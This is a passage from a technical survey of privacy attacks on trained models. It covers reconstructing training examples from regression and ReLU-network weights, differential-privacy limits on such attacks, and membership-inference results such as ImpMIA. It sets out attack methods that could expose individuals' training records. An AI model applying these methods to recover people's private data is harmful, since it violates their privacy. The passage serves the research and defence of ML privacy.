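For linear and logistic regression, an attacker who knows the trained model and all but one of the training examples can provably calculate the missing example exactly. Suppose developers fit a line $wx + b$ to three points by least squares and get $w = b = 0.5$. The attacker knows two of the points, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. At the best fit the gradient is zero, so the errors (prediction minus target) add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by $x$. The known errors are 0.5 and −1, so the missing one is 0.5. The known products are 0 and −1, so the missing product is 1.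 Dividing 1 by 0.5 gives $x = 2$. The line predicts 1.5 there, so the target is 1.

This is the division trick from the toy network again, with the constant term $b$ fixing the scale. It works however well the model generalizes, but it needs an exact optimum and a non-zero error on the missing example. It also depends heavily on knowing all the others, because with two examples missing there are more unknowns than equations. (The printed theorem's formula for the label multiplies two terms that should be added.)

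Balle and colleagues have no such formula for neural networks. Instead, they trained thousands of networks, each on the known examples plus a different substitute for the missing one. They then trained another network to work out the substitute from the weights. They compared the reconstruction's error with that of the closest image the attacker already had. On CIFAR-10, the average squared error per pixel value was 0.0049, against 0.0291 for the closest image, so the attacker was not just returning an image it already had. This experimental result gives no guarantee for other networks.

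### Guarantees that every attack fails

A theorem about an attack guarantees that one procedure succeeds on all the networks the theorem covers, whereas a theorem about a defence has to guarantee that every procedure fails, including those nobody has invented yet.

Differential privacy makes such a promise by limiting the influence of any one example. A randomized training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $E$ of possible results,

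$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

The probability is over the randomness of the training algorithm alone, so the guarantee holds for every data set. Developers usually achieve it by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise, which tends to reduce accuracy. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. As Cohen and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that ordinary training is unsafe, since showing that it is unsafe requires an attack.

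When $\delta = 0$, Balle and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows all the other examples succeeds with probability at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\kappa$ is the success rate of the best guess made without the model. The proof is short. If the developers had trained on an unrelated example instead of the target, the attacker's output would be independent of the target and would match it with probability at most $\kappa$. Putting the target back can raise that probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

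How much protection this gives depends on how hard the target is to guess. For a random four-digit PIN, $\kappa$ is 0.0001. The bound is 0.03% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 30% at $\varepsilon = 8$, and by $\varepsilon = 10$ it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the attacker's chance of success. An input of 3,072 numbers is much harder to guess. If the attacker knows only that its length is at most 1, and success means coming within a distance of 0.5, then $\kappa$ is at most $2^{-3072}$, and even at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ the attacker succeeds with probability below $10^{-490}$.

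A real attacker may know much more than that. If the target is one of two equally likely photographs, $\kappa$ is 1/2 and the bound gives no protection once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.69. The attacker's task is then effectively membership inference, which requires much stronger privacy to prevent. The guarantee also weakens if an image occurs several times in the training set. With ten copies, the factor for removing them all is $e^{10\varepsilon}$.

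### A threshold at the dimension of the data

These bounds leave open whether reconstruction becomes possible once the privacy guarantee is weak enough. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, answer this for linear regression. They use a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which requires

$$D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\Vert\,M(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 1.$$

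$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A smaller $\rho$ means more privacy, and $\rho \approx 1.05$ implies $\varepsilon = 8$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

Their impossibility theorem covers any training algorithm with this property, including one for deep networks, and any attack by someone who knows the other examples. The target $x$ must be independent of those examples and have a probability density. Every reconstruction $\hat x$ then satisfies

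$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{d}\big(h - \rho\big)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the target and $h$ is its differential entropy, a measure of the attacker's uncertainty, after rescaling the target to an average squared length of $d$. If the values are independent and normally distributed around zero, the right-hand side simplifies to $e^{-2\rho/d}$. Answering with all zeros gives a relative error of 1. With $\rho = d/10$ no attack can get the error below 0.82, and with $\rho = d$ the limit is 0.14.

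In the other direction, they prove that a simple attack works when $\rho$ is much larger than $d$. The developers fit a linear model with a penalty on large weights and a cap on each example's influence, and then add normally distributed noise to the weights. The attacker computes the gradient of the known examples' loss at the noisy weights. Without the noise, this gradient would point exactly along the missing example, for the same reason as in the three-point regression. With it, the relative squared error is at most a constant times $d/\rho$, once the attacker has settled the sign and scale of the result. The theorem assumes:

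- well-behaved inputs of bounded length, and labels with random noise
- at least on the order of $d$ training examples
- a sufficiently strong penalty and a sufficiently low cap

The transition is "sharp" in the sense that both theorems place it at the same order of magnitude, but the error doesn't jump at $\rho = d$.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also ran the attack on a model trained on 2,160 ImageNet photographs to tell elephants from pandas. They resized the images to between 12 and 12,288 numbers each, and at every size the error fell as $\rho$ passed roughly $d$. The largest images had far more numbers than the training set had photographs, so the pattern seems to extend somewhat beyond the theorem. However, each point averages only six attacked images, and the stated $\rho$ doesn't include the privacy loss from choosing the training settings.

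If the data lie in a known subspace of $s$ dimensions, the threshold falls from $d$ to $s$. Photographs are partly predictable, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker who kept only the $s$ main directions of variation did better at the same $\rho$ as $s$ decreased, until $s$ was too small to describe a photograph. So $d = 3{,}072$ does not by itself justify using $\rho = 1{,}000$ for every collection of CIFAR-10 images.

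The success measure also matters, because an average error of 0.82 is compatible with an attack that recovers the target perfectly 18% of the time and otherwise answers with zeros. The impossibility theorem therefore can't exclude such an attack at $\rho = d/10$, but Balle and colleagues' bound on the probability of success can. Under that bound, the chance of reducing the relative squared error to about 0.1 for 3,072 independent normal values is less than $10^{-362}$.

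The positive result covers only this linear model, this way of adding noise, and an attacker who knows all the other examples. It is still unknown whether attacks on privately trained neural networks start to work at a similar $\rho$.

### What failed attacks and narrow proofs can settle

A claim of safety covers every attack, so failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are. Balle and colleagues trained 5 million networks on digits to prepare their neural-network attack, but it still failed when the attacker didn't know the starting weights. On CIFAR-10 it also failed against networks with ReLUs. Later that year, Haim and colleagues recovered CIFAR-10 images from ReLU networks without knowing the starting weights. Their networks were much larger and had fewer training images, so the two results don't conflict, but the second shows that ReLUs and secret starting weights don't protect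 training data in general.

A single successful attack refutes a general claim of safety, even if the proof covers only an artificial case. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, study algorithms for estimating an average, a simple convex learning problem. They consider any algorithm that uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss on every data distribution (here $\varepsilon$ measures error, not privacy). For each such algorithm, there is a distribution on which an attacker can, with high probability, recover a constant fraction of the training examples exactly. The attack runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

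The assumptions strongly favour the attacker, who designs the distribution and knows its average. The number of values per example must also grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of examples, so doubling the training set requires at least 256 times as many values per example. The attacker picks the distribution after seeing which algorithm the developers use, so Levi and Dagan do not prove that a single distribution defeats every algorithm. They also do not prove that any particular trained model is vulnerable.

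Even so, nobody can promise an algorithm for this problem that is accurate on every distribution with so few examples and also prevents reconstruction on every distribution. Developers could make a narrower claim, for instance that their algorithm prevents reconstruction on photographs. The theorem doesn't contradict that claim, but they would have to prove it separately.

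## Proved reconstruction for one-dimensional inputs

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that an attacker can partly reconstruct the training data of a ReLU network that takes a single number as input, such as a classifier that judges patients by one blood measurement. The attacker can turn the network's weights into a finite list of numbers, at least a quarter of which are training examples. The fraction doesn't depend on the width of the network or the size of the training set. The theorems apply to two-layer networks with biases in the first layer, at an exact KKT point, and assume that the attacker knows the weights and the margin $m$. The paper has changed since 2024, and this section describes the theorems in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

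### Kinks and crossings

The graph of a two-layer ReLU network with one-dimensional input consists of straight pieces and can bend only where a neuron switches on or off. A neuron with input weight $w_j$ and bias $b_j$ switches at $x = -b_j/w_j$, which is called its kink. The neuron faces right if $w_j$ is positive, meaning that it is on to the right of its kink, and faces left if $w_j$ is negative.

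The attacker looks for crossings, the inputs at which the output is exactly $m$ or $-m$. Every training example on the margin is a crossing. A sloping piece reaches each value at most once, so it has at most two crossings, which the attacker finds by solving two linear equations. The list of crossings is therefore finite unless some piece is constant at $m$ or $-m$.

The simplest case has one neuron and one training example. The example must be on the margin, because otherwise its multiplier would be zero and stationarity would make every weight zero. The one-neuron network from earlier, with $v = 0.669$, $w = 0.598$, $b = 0.299$ and a margin of 1, has a single crossing. Solving $0.669\,(0.598x + 0.299) = 1$ gives the training input, $x = 2$. Dividing $w$ by $b$ gave the same answer without the margin. (The published proof overlooks an example at $x = 0$. The output is then constant, so every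 input is a crossing, although the division still works.)

Now take two examples, $x = 1$ with label +1 and $x = -1$ with label −1, and the network

$$\Phi(x) = 0.5\,[x+1]_+ - 0.5\,[1-x]_+ .$$

Between −1 and 1, both neurons are on and the output is $x$. Above 1, only the first neuron is on and the output is $0.5x + 0.5$, which is greater than 1. Below −1, the output is $0.5x - 0.5$, which is less than −1. The output therefore equals 1 only at $x = 1$ and −1 only at $x = -1$, so an attacker who lists these crossings gets exactly the two training examples.

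This network is a KKT point once the weights are scaled correctly across the layers. Input weights and biases of size 0.595 and output weights of size 0.841 give the same function and satisfy the KKT conditions with both multipliers equal to 0.707. The network would still be a KKT point if the training set contained a million more examples above 1 with label +1 and a million more below −1 with label −1. Those examples are off the margin, so they don't appear among the crossings.

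### Why three kinks in a row enclose a training example

In larger networks some crossings might not be training examples, so the proof has to limit how many false ones there can be. It does this by looking at where the kinks can lie. Dividing the stationarity equation for a neuron's bias by the one for its input weight gives

$$-\frac{b_j}{w_j} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ on}} \lambda_i y_i}{\sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ on}} \lambda_i y_i\, x_i}.$$

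The output weight $v_j$ has cancelled, so the position of the kink depends only on which margin examples switch the neuron on. If two right-facing neurons have no margin example between their kinks or at either of them, they are on for the same margin examples, and the formula gives them the same kink. Two different right-facing kinks must therefore have a margin example between them or at one of them, and the same holds for left-facing kinks.

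Among any three neighbouring kinks, at least two face the same way, so some training example between the first and third kinks lies on the margin. The network's output over this interval consists of two straight pieces, and if neither lies flat on the margin, they cross it at most four times. Theorem 4.2 of Smorodinsky and colleagues therefore gives at most four candidates, at least one of which is a training example.

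The same reasoning shows why the network's width doesn't matter. At most two kinks can lie strictly between neighbouring margin examples, one facing each way. At most one kink lies outside the whole set of margin examples, and each margin example can have a kink exactly on it. With 20 examples on the margin, a network therefore has at most 59 different kinks, even if it has 10,000 neurons.

Six examples are enough to see the theorem at work. Put them at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, with labels −, +, −, +, −, +. A network that joins the six outputs by straight lines is

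$$\Phi(x) = 0.5\big([x+1]_+ - [1-x]_+\big) - 1.5\big([x-1]_+ - [-x-1]_+\big) + 2\big([x-3]_+ - [-x-3]_+\big).$$

With the weights balanced between the layers, the network satisfies the KKT conditions, with multipliers of about 1.58 for the outer pair, 3.87 for the middle pair and 3.70 for the inner pair. Its kinks are at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The window from −3 to 1 contains the crossings −3, −1 and 1, and the window from −1 to 3 contains −1, 1 and 3, all of which are training examples. The theorem does not cover the examples at −5 and 5, because they lie outside the outermost kinks, but an attacker who lists every crossing finds them too.

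### Pieces that lie flat on the margin

A piece that is flat at $m$ or $-m$ contains infinitely many crossings, so the attacker needs another way to choose candidates there. Theorem 4.3 covers a network that is flat on the margin, then slopes for one piece, then is flat on the margin again. The slope must lead from $-m$ to $m$ or the reverse, since a straight line between equal heights would be flat. The theorem assumes that

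- some neuron is on for every training example, and
- the network is a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem.

It concludes that at least one of the two kinks at the ends of the sloping piece is a training example, so the attacker adds both to the list.

The published proof contains an error. It assumes that neither kink is at a training example, then changes the two neurons slightly and uses the always-on neuron to keep the outputs for all training examples the same. It concludes that some such change reduces the norm of the weights, which is impossible at a local optimum. But at a KKT point the weights are a sum of the network's gradients at the training examples, so any small change that keeps those outputs fixed is perpendicular to the weights and can't change their norm to first order. The proof gets a smaller norm because it takes the products $v_j w_j$ of the two neurons to be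 opposite, when the flat pieces make them equal.

The theorem is nevertheless true, and a shorter argument proves it without local optimality. Suppose again that neither kink is a training example. No training example lies between the kinks either, because the output there is strictly between $-m$ and $m$. Every example is thus to the left or to the right of the sloping piece. Write

$$L(x) = \sum_{i \text{ left}} \lambda_i y_i\,(x_i x + 1), \qquad R(x) = \sum_{i \text{ right}} \lambda_i y_i\,(x_i x + 1).$$

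One kink belongs to a right-facing neuron $a$ and the other to a left-facing neuron $b$. By stationarity, the input to $a$ is $v_a R(x)$ and the input to $b$ is $v_b L(x)$, so $R$ is zero at one kink and $L$ is zero at the other. Neuron $a$ contributes a slope of $v_a^2 R'$ to the right-hand flat piece, and $b$ contributes $v_b^2 L'$ to the left-hand one. All other neurons contribute the same slope to both pieces, and the total slope of each piece is zero, so $v_a^2 R' = v_b^2 L'$. The lines $L$ and $R$ therefore slope the same way, and their sum is zero somewhere between the two kinks. But the input to an always-on neuron is a multiple of $L(x) + R(x)$, so it changes sign between the kinks. The neuron is then off for all the examples on one side, which contradicts the assumption.

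### From windows to a list

Theorem 4.4 combines the two results. Under the assumptions of Theorem 4.3, the algorithm moves along the kinks from left to right, building a list of candidates. When it finds two neighbouring pieces that are not flat on the margin, it adds their crossings, and when it finds a sloping piece between two flat ones, it adds the two kinks at its ends. Each step adds at most four candidates, at least one of which is a training example, so Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that at least a quarter of the list consists of training examples.

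That count works only if different steps contribute different training examples. A second algorithm in the paper's appendix moves one kink at a time, so its windows overlap. The same training example can then be the genuine candidate in several windows, while each window adds new false ones. Theorem 4.2 doesn't rule out that three neighbouring pieces with two crossings each yield six candidates but only one training example. The attacker can restore the guarantee by using only windows that share no points, but this makes the list shorter.

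The list can also be empty. Neither theorem applies to the network for the examples at 1 and −1, because it has only two kinks, even though its crossings reveal the whole training set. With five or more kinks, at least one of the two patterns must occur. Smorodinsky and colleagues exclude degenerate cases, such as a network with at most two straight pieces. Even a network with thousands of neurons can have that few pieces if the neurons share their kinks.

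The appendix algorithm uses only Theorem 4.2, so it doesn't require an always-on neuron or a local optimum. With separate windows, it gives the same one-in-four guarantee. It finds nothing only when there are too few kinks or when flat and sloping pieces alternate throughout. It would work on the six-example network, where Theorem 4.4 doesn't apply because no neuron is on for all six examples.

### How strong the assumptions are

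Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that an always-on neuron is typical of highly overparameterized networks. But it also depends on the data, and for some data no width is enough. With examples at 1 and −1, stationarity requires a neuron that is on for both to have input $2v\lambda_1$ at the first and $-2v\lambda_2$ at the second. These have opposite signs, so no neuron can be on for both at a KKT point, although about a quarter of neurons drawn from a normal distribution are on for both at the start of training. With examples at −1, 0 and 1 labelled −, + and −, however, the network $1 - 2[x]_+ - 2[-x]_+$ is a KKT point, and its constant 1 comes from an always-on neuron.

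The theorem does not need local optimality, which would be a serious restriction. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) gives a one-dimensional version of a two-neuron example from Vardi and colleagues in which training can end at a network that is not locally optimal. The training inputs are 4 and −4, both labelled +1, and the final network gives the same output for every input. With two neurons and independent, normally distributed starting weights of equal variance, this happens about 0.6% of the time. A constant network has no kinks, and an attacker can learn from it only that the inputs, weighted by their multipliers, average zero. Assuming local optimality excludes this network, but the algorithm would return an empty list for it anyway.

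The attacker also needs to know the margin. In the two-example network, where the margin is 1, an attacker who assumes 0.8 gets 0.8 and −0.8, and one who assumes 1.2 gets 1.4 and −1.4. But knowing the margin can make up for unfinished training. When the one-neuron network, trained from its larger starting weights, reached a loss of one millionth, it had $v = 2.5$, $w = 2.4$ and $b = 0.7$, and dividing $w$ by $b$ gave 3.4 instead of 2. The margin was then 13.75, and solving $2.5\,(2.4x + 0.7) = 13.75$ gives exactly 2. This works because the example with the smallest output is on the current margin by definition, however far training is from its limit. If the attacker's estimate of the margin is 10% too high, the answer is 2.23.

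The attacker does not need most of the weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues note that an attacker who can query the network and knows where it bends can reconstruct each straight piece from its values, and so find the crossings.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the weights are at an exact KKT point, since training usually only approaches one. Smorodinsky and colleagues give a stability argument for weights within distance $\varepsilon$ of such a point. Kinks and crossings move continuously with the weights, so each candidate moves by at most some $r(\varepsilon)$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the attacker replaces each candidate $\hat x$ with the interval $[\hat x - r(\varepsilon), \hat x + r(\varepsilon)]$, at least a quarter of the intervals contain a training example.

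This requires the relevant neurons' weights and the slopes of the pieces to be bounded away from zero. On a piece with a slope of 0.01, an output error of 0.1 moves a crossing by 10. An attacker would also have to know $\varepsilon$, which the paper doesn't bound for an actual trained network. An approximate KKT point nearly satisfies the equations, but it may not be near a point that satisfies them exactly.

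Wide networks raise a further problem because many of their neurons share a kink only in the limit. After finite training, those kinks are close together but not identical, so three kinks in a row may have no training example between them. The attacker would have to group nearby kinks first, and the stability argument doesn't include a method for doing so.

### What a one-in-four list is worth

An attacker who picks a number from the list at random has at least a 25% chance of picking a training example. If the inputs are measurements with many digits, a guess made without the network would almost never be right, so the list reveals a lot. The guarantee means less if the inputs are ages in whole years, because many ages will occur in any large training set. But the attacker can then discard every candidate that isn't a whole number, which may leave a shorter and more reliable list.

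One quarter is also a worst case, and every crossing in the two-example and six-example networks is genuine. The frequency of false crossings in practice is unknown, because Smorodinsky and colleagues ran experiments only on membership inference.

The attacker may be able to separate the training points from the false candidates in the list. Once the candidates' positions are fixed, stationarity is a set of linear equations in the multipliers, and a candidate whose multiplier must be zero is not needed to explain the weights. Nobody has proved that this would remove the false candidates in one dimension. *ImpMIA* does something similar for larger networks by selecting from a pool the candidates that best satisfy the KKT conditions.

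The theorem guarantees much less about the share of the training set that the attacker recovers. Safran and colleagues proved that if a two-layer network with $r$ neurons could produce all the labels, gradient flow that reaches a low enough loss converges to a network with at most $32r + 67$ straight pieces, whatever its width. If the labels change only once along the number line, two neurons can produce them, so the bound is 131 pieces. Unless one of these pieces lies flat on the margin, they cross the margin at most 262 times. From a million different training inputs, the attacker would then recover at most 262, all on the margin, and possibly only two, though this would still expose the people whose records they are.

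### Why the proof stops at one dimension

The list is finite because a sloping line reaches a given height only once. With two-dimensional inputs, the graph consists of flat facets, and the inputs at which a facet reaches height $m$ form a line segment. For CIFAR-10 images, they form a 3,071-dimensional surface. An attacker who knows that a training image lies on that surface has learned almost nothing useful about the image.

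The argument about kinks also fails. On a line, a neuron can face only left or right, so among three kinks two must face the same way. In a plane, each neuron switches along a line that can point in any direction, so neurons have no left-to-right order, and no two of three neighbouring neurons need face the same way. Restricting the network to a line through the input space again gives a piecewise linear function of one variable, but a line chosen without knowledge of the data will almost certainly miss every training example.

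Even a better proof technique would have to deal with the result of Refael and colleagues that the stationarity equations can have infinitely many solutions in two or more dimensions. Deeper networks are also an obstacle. With one input, their graphs are still piecewise linear, but a kink can depend on several layers of weights, so the simple formula for its position no longer holds. Smorodinsky and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem, and for high-dimensional inputs they prove results about membership inference instead of reconstruction.

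## Proved membership inference in high dimension, and the step to reconstruction

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that membership inference succeeds for high-dimensional inputs. This is a weaker result than their partial reconstruction for one-dimensional inputs. The proof relies on random inputs being almost at right angles to one another when the dimension is high enough.

### Examples at right angles

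The inner product $x \cdot x'$ measures how much two inputs overlap, and it is zero when they are at right angles. Suppose first that all the training examples are exactly at right angles, and that a two-layer network without biases has reached an exact KKT point. Each neuron's input weights are then a weighted sum of training examples. When the network receives the training example $x_k$, the other examples in that sum have an inner product of zero with it, so only its own term counts:

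$$y_k\,\Phi(x_k) = \lambda_k\, \lVert x_k \rVert^2 \sum_{j \text{ on}} v_j^2$$

If $\lambda_k$ were zero, the network's output on $x_k$ would be zero and it would not classify $x_k$ correctly. Every multiplier must therefore be positive, and by complementary slackness every training example is on the margin. A new input orthogonal to all the training examples gets an output of zero, so the attacker can distinguish it from a training example by the output alone.

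Real examples overlap a little. The theorem therefore makes two assumptions about the distribution that the $n$ training examples come from, where $d$ is the number of values in each input and $\tau$ is a small number:

- For two independent examples, $n\,|x \cdot x'|$ is small compared with $d$, with probability at least $1 - \tau/n^2$.
- The squared length of an example is at least a constant times $d$, with probability at least $1 - \tau/n$.

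The labels can be anything. Write $m$ for the margin, $r$ for the largest size of an inner product between two different examples (including the fresh one), and $\ell$ for the length of the shortest training example. Theorem 3.2 of Smorodinsky and colleagues concerns two-layer ReLU networks at an exact KKT point, with biases in the first layer. With probability at least $1 - 2\tau$, the output at every training example is exactly $m$ or $-m$. At a fresh example from the same distribution, with probability at least $1 - 4\tau$, the size of the output is at most of the order of

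$$\frac{n\,r}{\ell^2}\; m,$$

which becomes negligible compared with $m$ as $d$ grows.

Random points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ meet the assumptions if $n$ is small compared with $\sqrt d / \log d$. The same holds for points drawn from normal distributions, or mixtures of them, whose centres are not too far from zero. For some of these mixtures, other researchers have proved that trained networks classify new examples well, so the leak can also occur in networks that have learned something useful. Such a network can classify a new example correctly even when its output is small, because the predicted class depends only on the output's sign.

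### Why the small overlaps don't add up

The proof must show that the $n - 1$ small inner products don't together outweigh the one large term. It defines each example's share in the network as its multiplier times the sum of $v_j^2$ over the neurons the example activates, taken separately for neurons with positive and negative output weights. Let $\alpha$ be the largest such share.

1. The example with the largest share has a positive multiplier, so it is on the margin. Its own term contributes at least $\alpha(\ell^2 + 1)$ to its output. Each other example can take away at most $2\alpha(r + 1)$. Hence $m \ge \alpha\,[\ell^2 + 1 - 2(n-1)(r+1)]$, which limits $\alpha$.
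2. An example with a multiplier of zero would have an output of at most $(n-1)(r+1)\alpha$. If the examples are close enough to right angles, this is less than $m$, which contradicts the fact that every training example reaches the margin. So no multiplier is zero.
3. The output at a fresh example is at most $2n(r+1)\alpha$.

(The 1 added to each inner product comes from the biases.)

With 20 training examples on the sphere in 10,000 dimensions, each example has squared length 10,000, and the inner product of two different examples is typically about $\sqrt d = 100$ in size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the network's output at a fresh example is therefore at most about $20 \cdot 100 / 10{,}000$, or a fifth of the margin.

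At this size, however, the constants are too large for the proof to give a bound. Twenty training examples and one fresh one form 210 pairs, and the largest inner product among them is typically about $3\sqrt d$, or 300, which makes the bracket in step 1 negative. The proof shows that the output on a fresh example is below the margin only once the dimension reaches about 55,000, and below half the margin only at about 126,000.

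The true output is probably much smaller than the bound, because the inner products have different signs and partly cancel. If they behave like independent random numbers, their sum grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, and a typical fresh output is nearer $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the margin. In the same example, that is about a twentieth of the margin.

Photographs are far from meeting the assumptions. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of about 200 after subtracting the average image, so with 500 training images the inner products between different images would have to be well below 0.4. Even random vectors of that length would typically have inner products of about 3.6.

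### What the attacker has to know

This attack does not use the network's weights. The attacker only needs to query the network and see its numerical output, but the predicted class alone is not enough. The attacker also needs some idea of the margin, and Smorodinsky and colleagues treat three cases.

If the attacker knows the margin, the test is simply whether the output's size is about $m$ or below $m/2$.

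An attacker who doesn't know the margin but has a few examples, at least one of them from the training set, can take the largest output among them, which is the margin with high probability. For example, an attacker with one leaked patient record from the training set could test whether any number of other records were also in it.

The last case requires only bounds on the margin. The attacker flags every example whose output exceeds the lower bound, and the assumption about inner products becomes stricter in proportion to the upper bound. The paper argues that these bounds are realistic. If half of the examples are on the margin and the average logistic loss is below 0.18, the margin must be at least 0.81. The paper states the weaker bound 0.37, and its derivation contains a slip. For the upper bound, the gradient shrinks roughly like $e^{-m}$ as the margin $m$ grows, so training practically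 stops before the margin passes $(\log d)^2$, which is 85 when the dimension $d$ is 10,000.

This range is too wide for the example with 20 points. If outputs on fresh points reach a fifth of the margin, a cut-off of 0.81 separates them from training examples only when the margin is below about 4. A network trained to a loss of one millionth has a margin of about 14 if all its training examples lie on the margin, so outputs on fresh points could reach 2.8. The attacker would need a better estimate of the margin or higher-dimensional data.

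### Experiments in lower dimensions

Smorodinsky and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in lower dimensions than the proof requires. They trained two-layer networks with 10,000 neurons on 20 points each, starting from small weights. The points came from two normal distributions centred at $(\pm 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the dimension ranged from 1 to 1,000. They tested each network on 5,000 fresh points and averaged over 10 runs.

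As the dimension rose, more training points came within 10% of the margin and fewer fresh points reached it. Nearly all fresh points were below the margin at 100 dimensions, compared with about 80% at 20 dimensions. This fits well with the rough estimate $\sqrt{n/d}$, which gives typical outputs of 0.45 times the margin at 100 dimensions and equal to the margin at 20.

In 500 dimensions, the separation improved during training, and false positives became rare well before it converged. Network width made no visible difference, as the theorem predicts.

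The paper reports a test accuracy of at least 85% for all these networks, but if each label records which of the two distributions a point came from, no classifier can exceed 84% on these data. With 20 training points in 1,000 dimensions, accuracy should be barely better than guessing. The separation in outputs doesn't depend on the reported accuracy, but the experiment is weak evidence about networks that classify well.

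The researchers also tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one on MNIST digits, which they resized to vary the number of pixels. Both networks showed the same trends. Digits overlap far more than random vectors do, so these results are better evidence that the effect extends beyond the theorem's assumptions, though a trend is much weaker than the clean separation in the theorem.

### Ranking candidates by their multipliers

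On ordinary photographs, many new images get larger outputs than some training images, so an attacker who has the weights should use them. *ImpMIA* describes an attack that does this with the stationarity condition. The attacker has a pool of labelled candidate images that includes the training set, and asks which of them best explain the weights:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, at candidate $i$, of the correct class's output minus the largest other output. Reconstruction requires searching for the images at which these gradients are taken. When the images are given, the attacker can compute every $g_i$, and only the multipliers are unknown. The equations are then linear, with one unknown per candidate instead of 3,073. If the gradients are linearly independent, the equations have at most one solution. At an exact KKT point, that solution assigns a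 multiplier of zero to every image outside the training set.

Real networks satisfy the equations only roughly, so the attack includes several steps to reduce noise. It discards candidates that the network misclassifies and adds a mirror image of each remaining one. It splits the weights into blocks of about 150,000 and fits the multipliers separately in each. The fit maximizes the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the weights, and penalizes negative multipliers. A candidate scores highly if its multiplier is consistently large across blocks. Small adjustments then favour images near the margin.

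The target was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with skip connections, trained on 25,000 images with random crops, mirroring and weight decay. This setup is much closer to ordinary practice than those in the reconstruction experiments. The main comparison was with LiRA and RMIA, two attacks that only need to query the target. Both train many reference models (256 in these tests) on parts of the pool, then compare the target's output on a candidate with the outputs of reference models that did and didn't train on it.

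The next table gives the percentage of training images that each attack ranked above every image outside the training set. For LiRA and RMIA it shows the better of two versions. In the upper rows, the attacker knew the training settings, the source of the data and the fraction of the pool used for training. In the lower rows, the attacker knew none of these, and most of the other images in the pool came from different collections.

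| Attacker's knowledge | Training images | LiRA | RMIA | *ImpMIA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | CIFAR-10 | 3.56 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| Full | CIFAR-100 | 15.25 | 20.44 | 6.73 |
| Full | CINIC-10 | 5.03 | 0.10 | 2.28 |
| None | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| None | CIFAR-100 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 5.26 |
| None | CINIC-10 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 2.47 |

With no outside knowledge, *ImpMIA* was clearly the best attack on all three collections. It also beat LiRA and RMIA on two other architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-50. With full knowledge, LiRA did better than *ImpMIA* on all three collections, and it still did when the researchers withheld only the training settings. When they changed only the pool, by taking some of the non-training images from other sources, *ImpMIA* did slightly better than LiRA on all three, though RMIA did best on CIFAR-100.

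The pool must also contain much of the training set. When the pool held only 10% of the training set, LiRA found 1.20% of the training images in a test sample without a false positive, and *ImpMIA* found 0.94%. The theory predicts some loss of performance in this case, because the weights then contain gradients from training images that are not in the pool.

The percentages are small, but 1.41% of 25,000 is still about 350 images. An outsider couldn't extract this list with the same confidence, because the researchers placed the cut-off just above the highest-ranked image from outside the training set, which requires knowing which images were in the training set.

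The results are evidence that the multipliers carry information about membership in realistic networks, including ones with skip connections. They don't show that these networks are close to a KKT point, since a rough correlation between multipliers and membership would be enough for the attack to work. The attack worked about equally well on networks trained without weight decay.

### From testing candidates to listing the training set

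Reconstructing an example also shows that it was in the training set, but a membership test doesn't by itself produce examples. Levi and Dagan prove that a membership test is enough for reconstruction when the attacker has a finite list from which the developers drew their data. The attacker tests every entry and outputs the ones that pass.

Their theorem concerns a game with these steps:

1. The adversary designs a family of data distributions. Chance picks one of them, and the adversary learns which.
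2. The adversary draws a list of $N = n^2/\delta$ candidates from it, where $\delta$ is the acceptable level of failure.
3. The developers draw $n$ training examples uniformly from the list and train a model.
4. The adversary sees the model and tests every candidate.

This works if the test meets two conditions. On average, at least a fraction $q$ of the training examples must pass it, with $\delta$ much smaller than $q$. A candidate outside the training set must pass with probability at most of the order of $\delta^2/n^2$. Then, with probability $1 - O(\delta)$, the output contains only training examples, and its average size is at least of the order of $qn$.

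For 100 training examples and a failure level of 0.01, the list has a million entries and the false-positive rate must be near one in a hundred million, which makes the expected number of false positives on the whole list about 0.01. The list must be this long so that the developers are unlikely to draw the same entry twice.

Experiments on image classifiers cannot come close to establishing these rates. In its largest test, *ImpMIA* ranked 250,000 candidates, of which 25,000 were training images. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, it found 3% of the training images, about 750, and wrongly flagged about 22 others. Such a list would still interest an attacker. But if only 100 of a million candidates were training images, the same rates would give 3 training images and 100 false positives.

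The strongest assumption is that the attacker designs the data. In practice developers choose their data, and the attacker has to find a list that contains it. That is possible when developers are known to have used part of a public collection, but not with hospital records, unless the attacker already has the hospital's files.

### Lists too long to check

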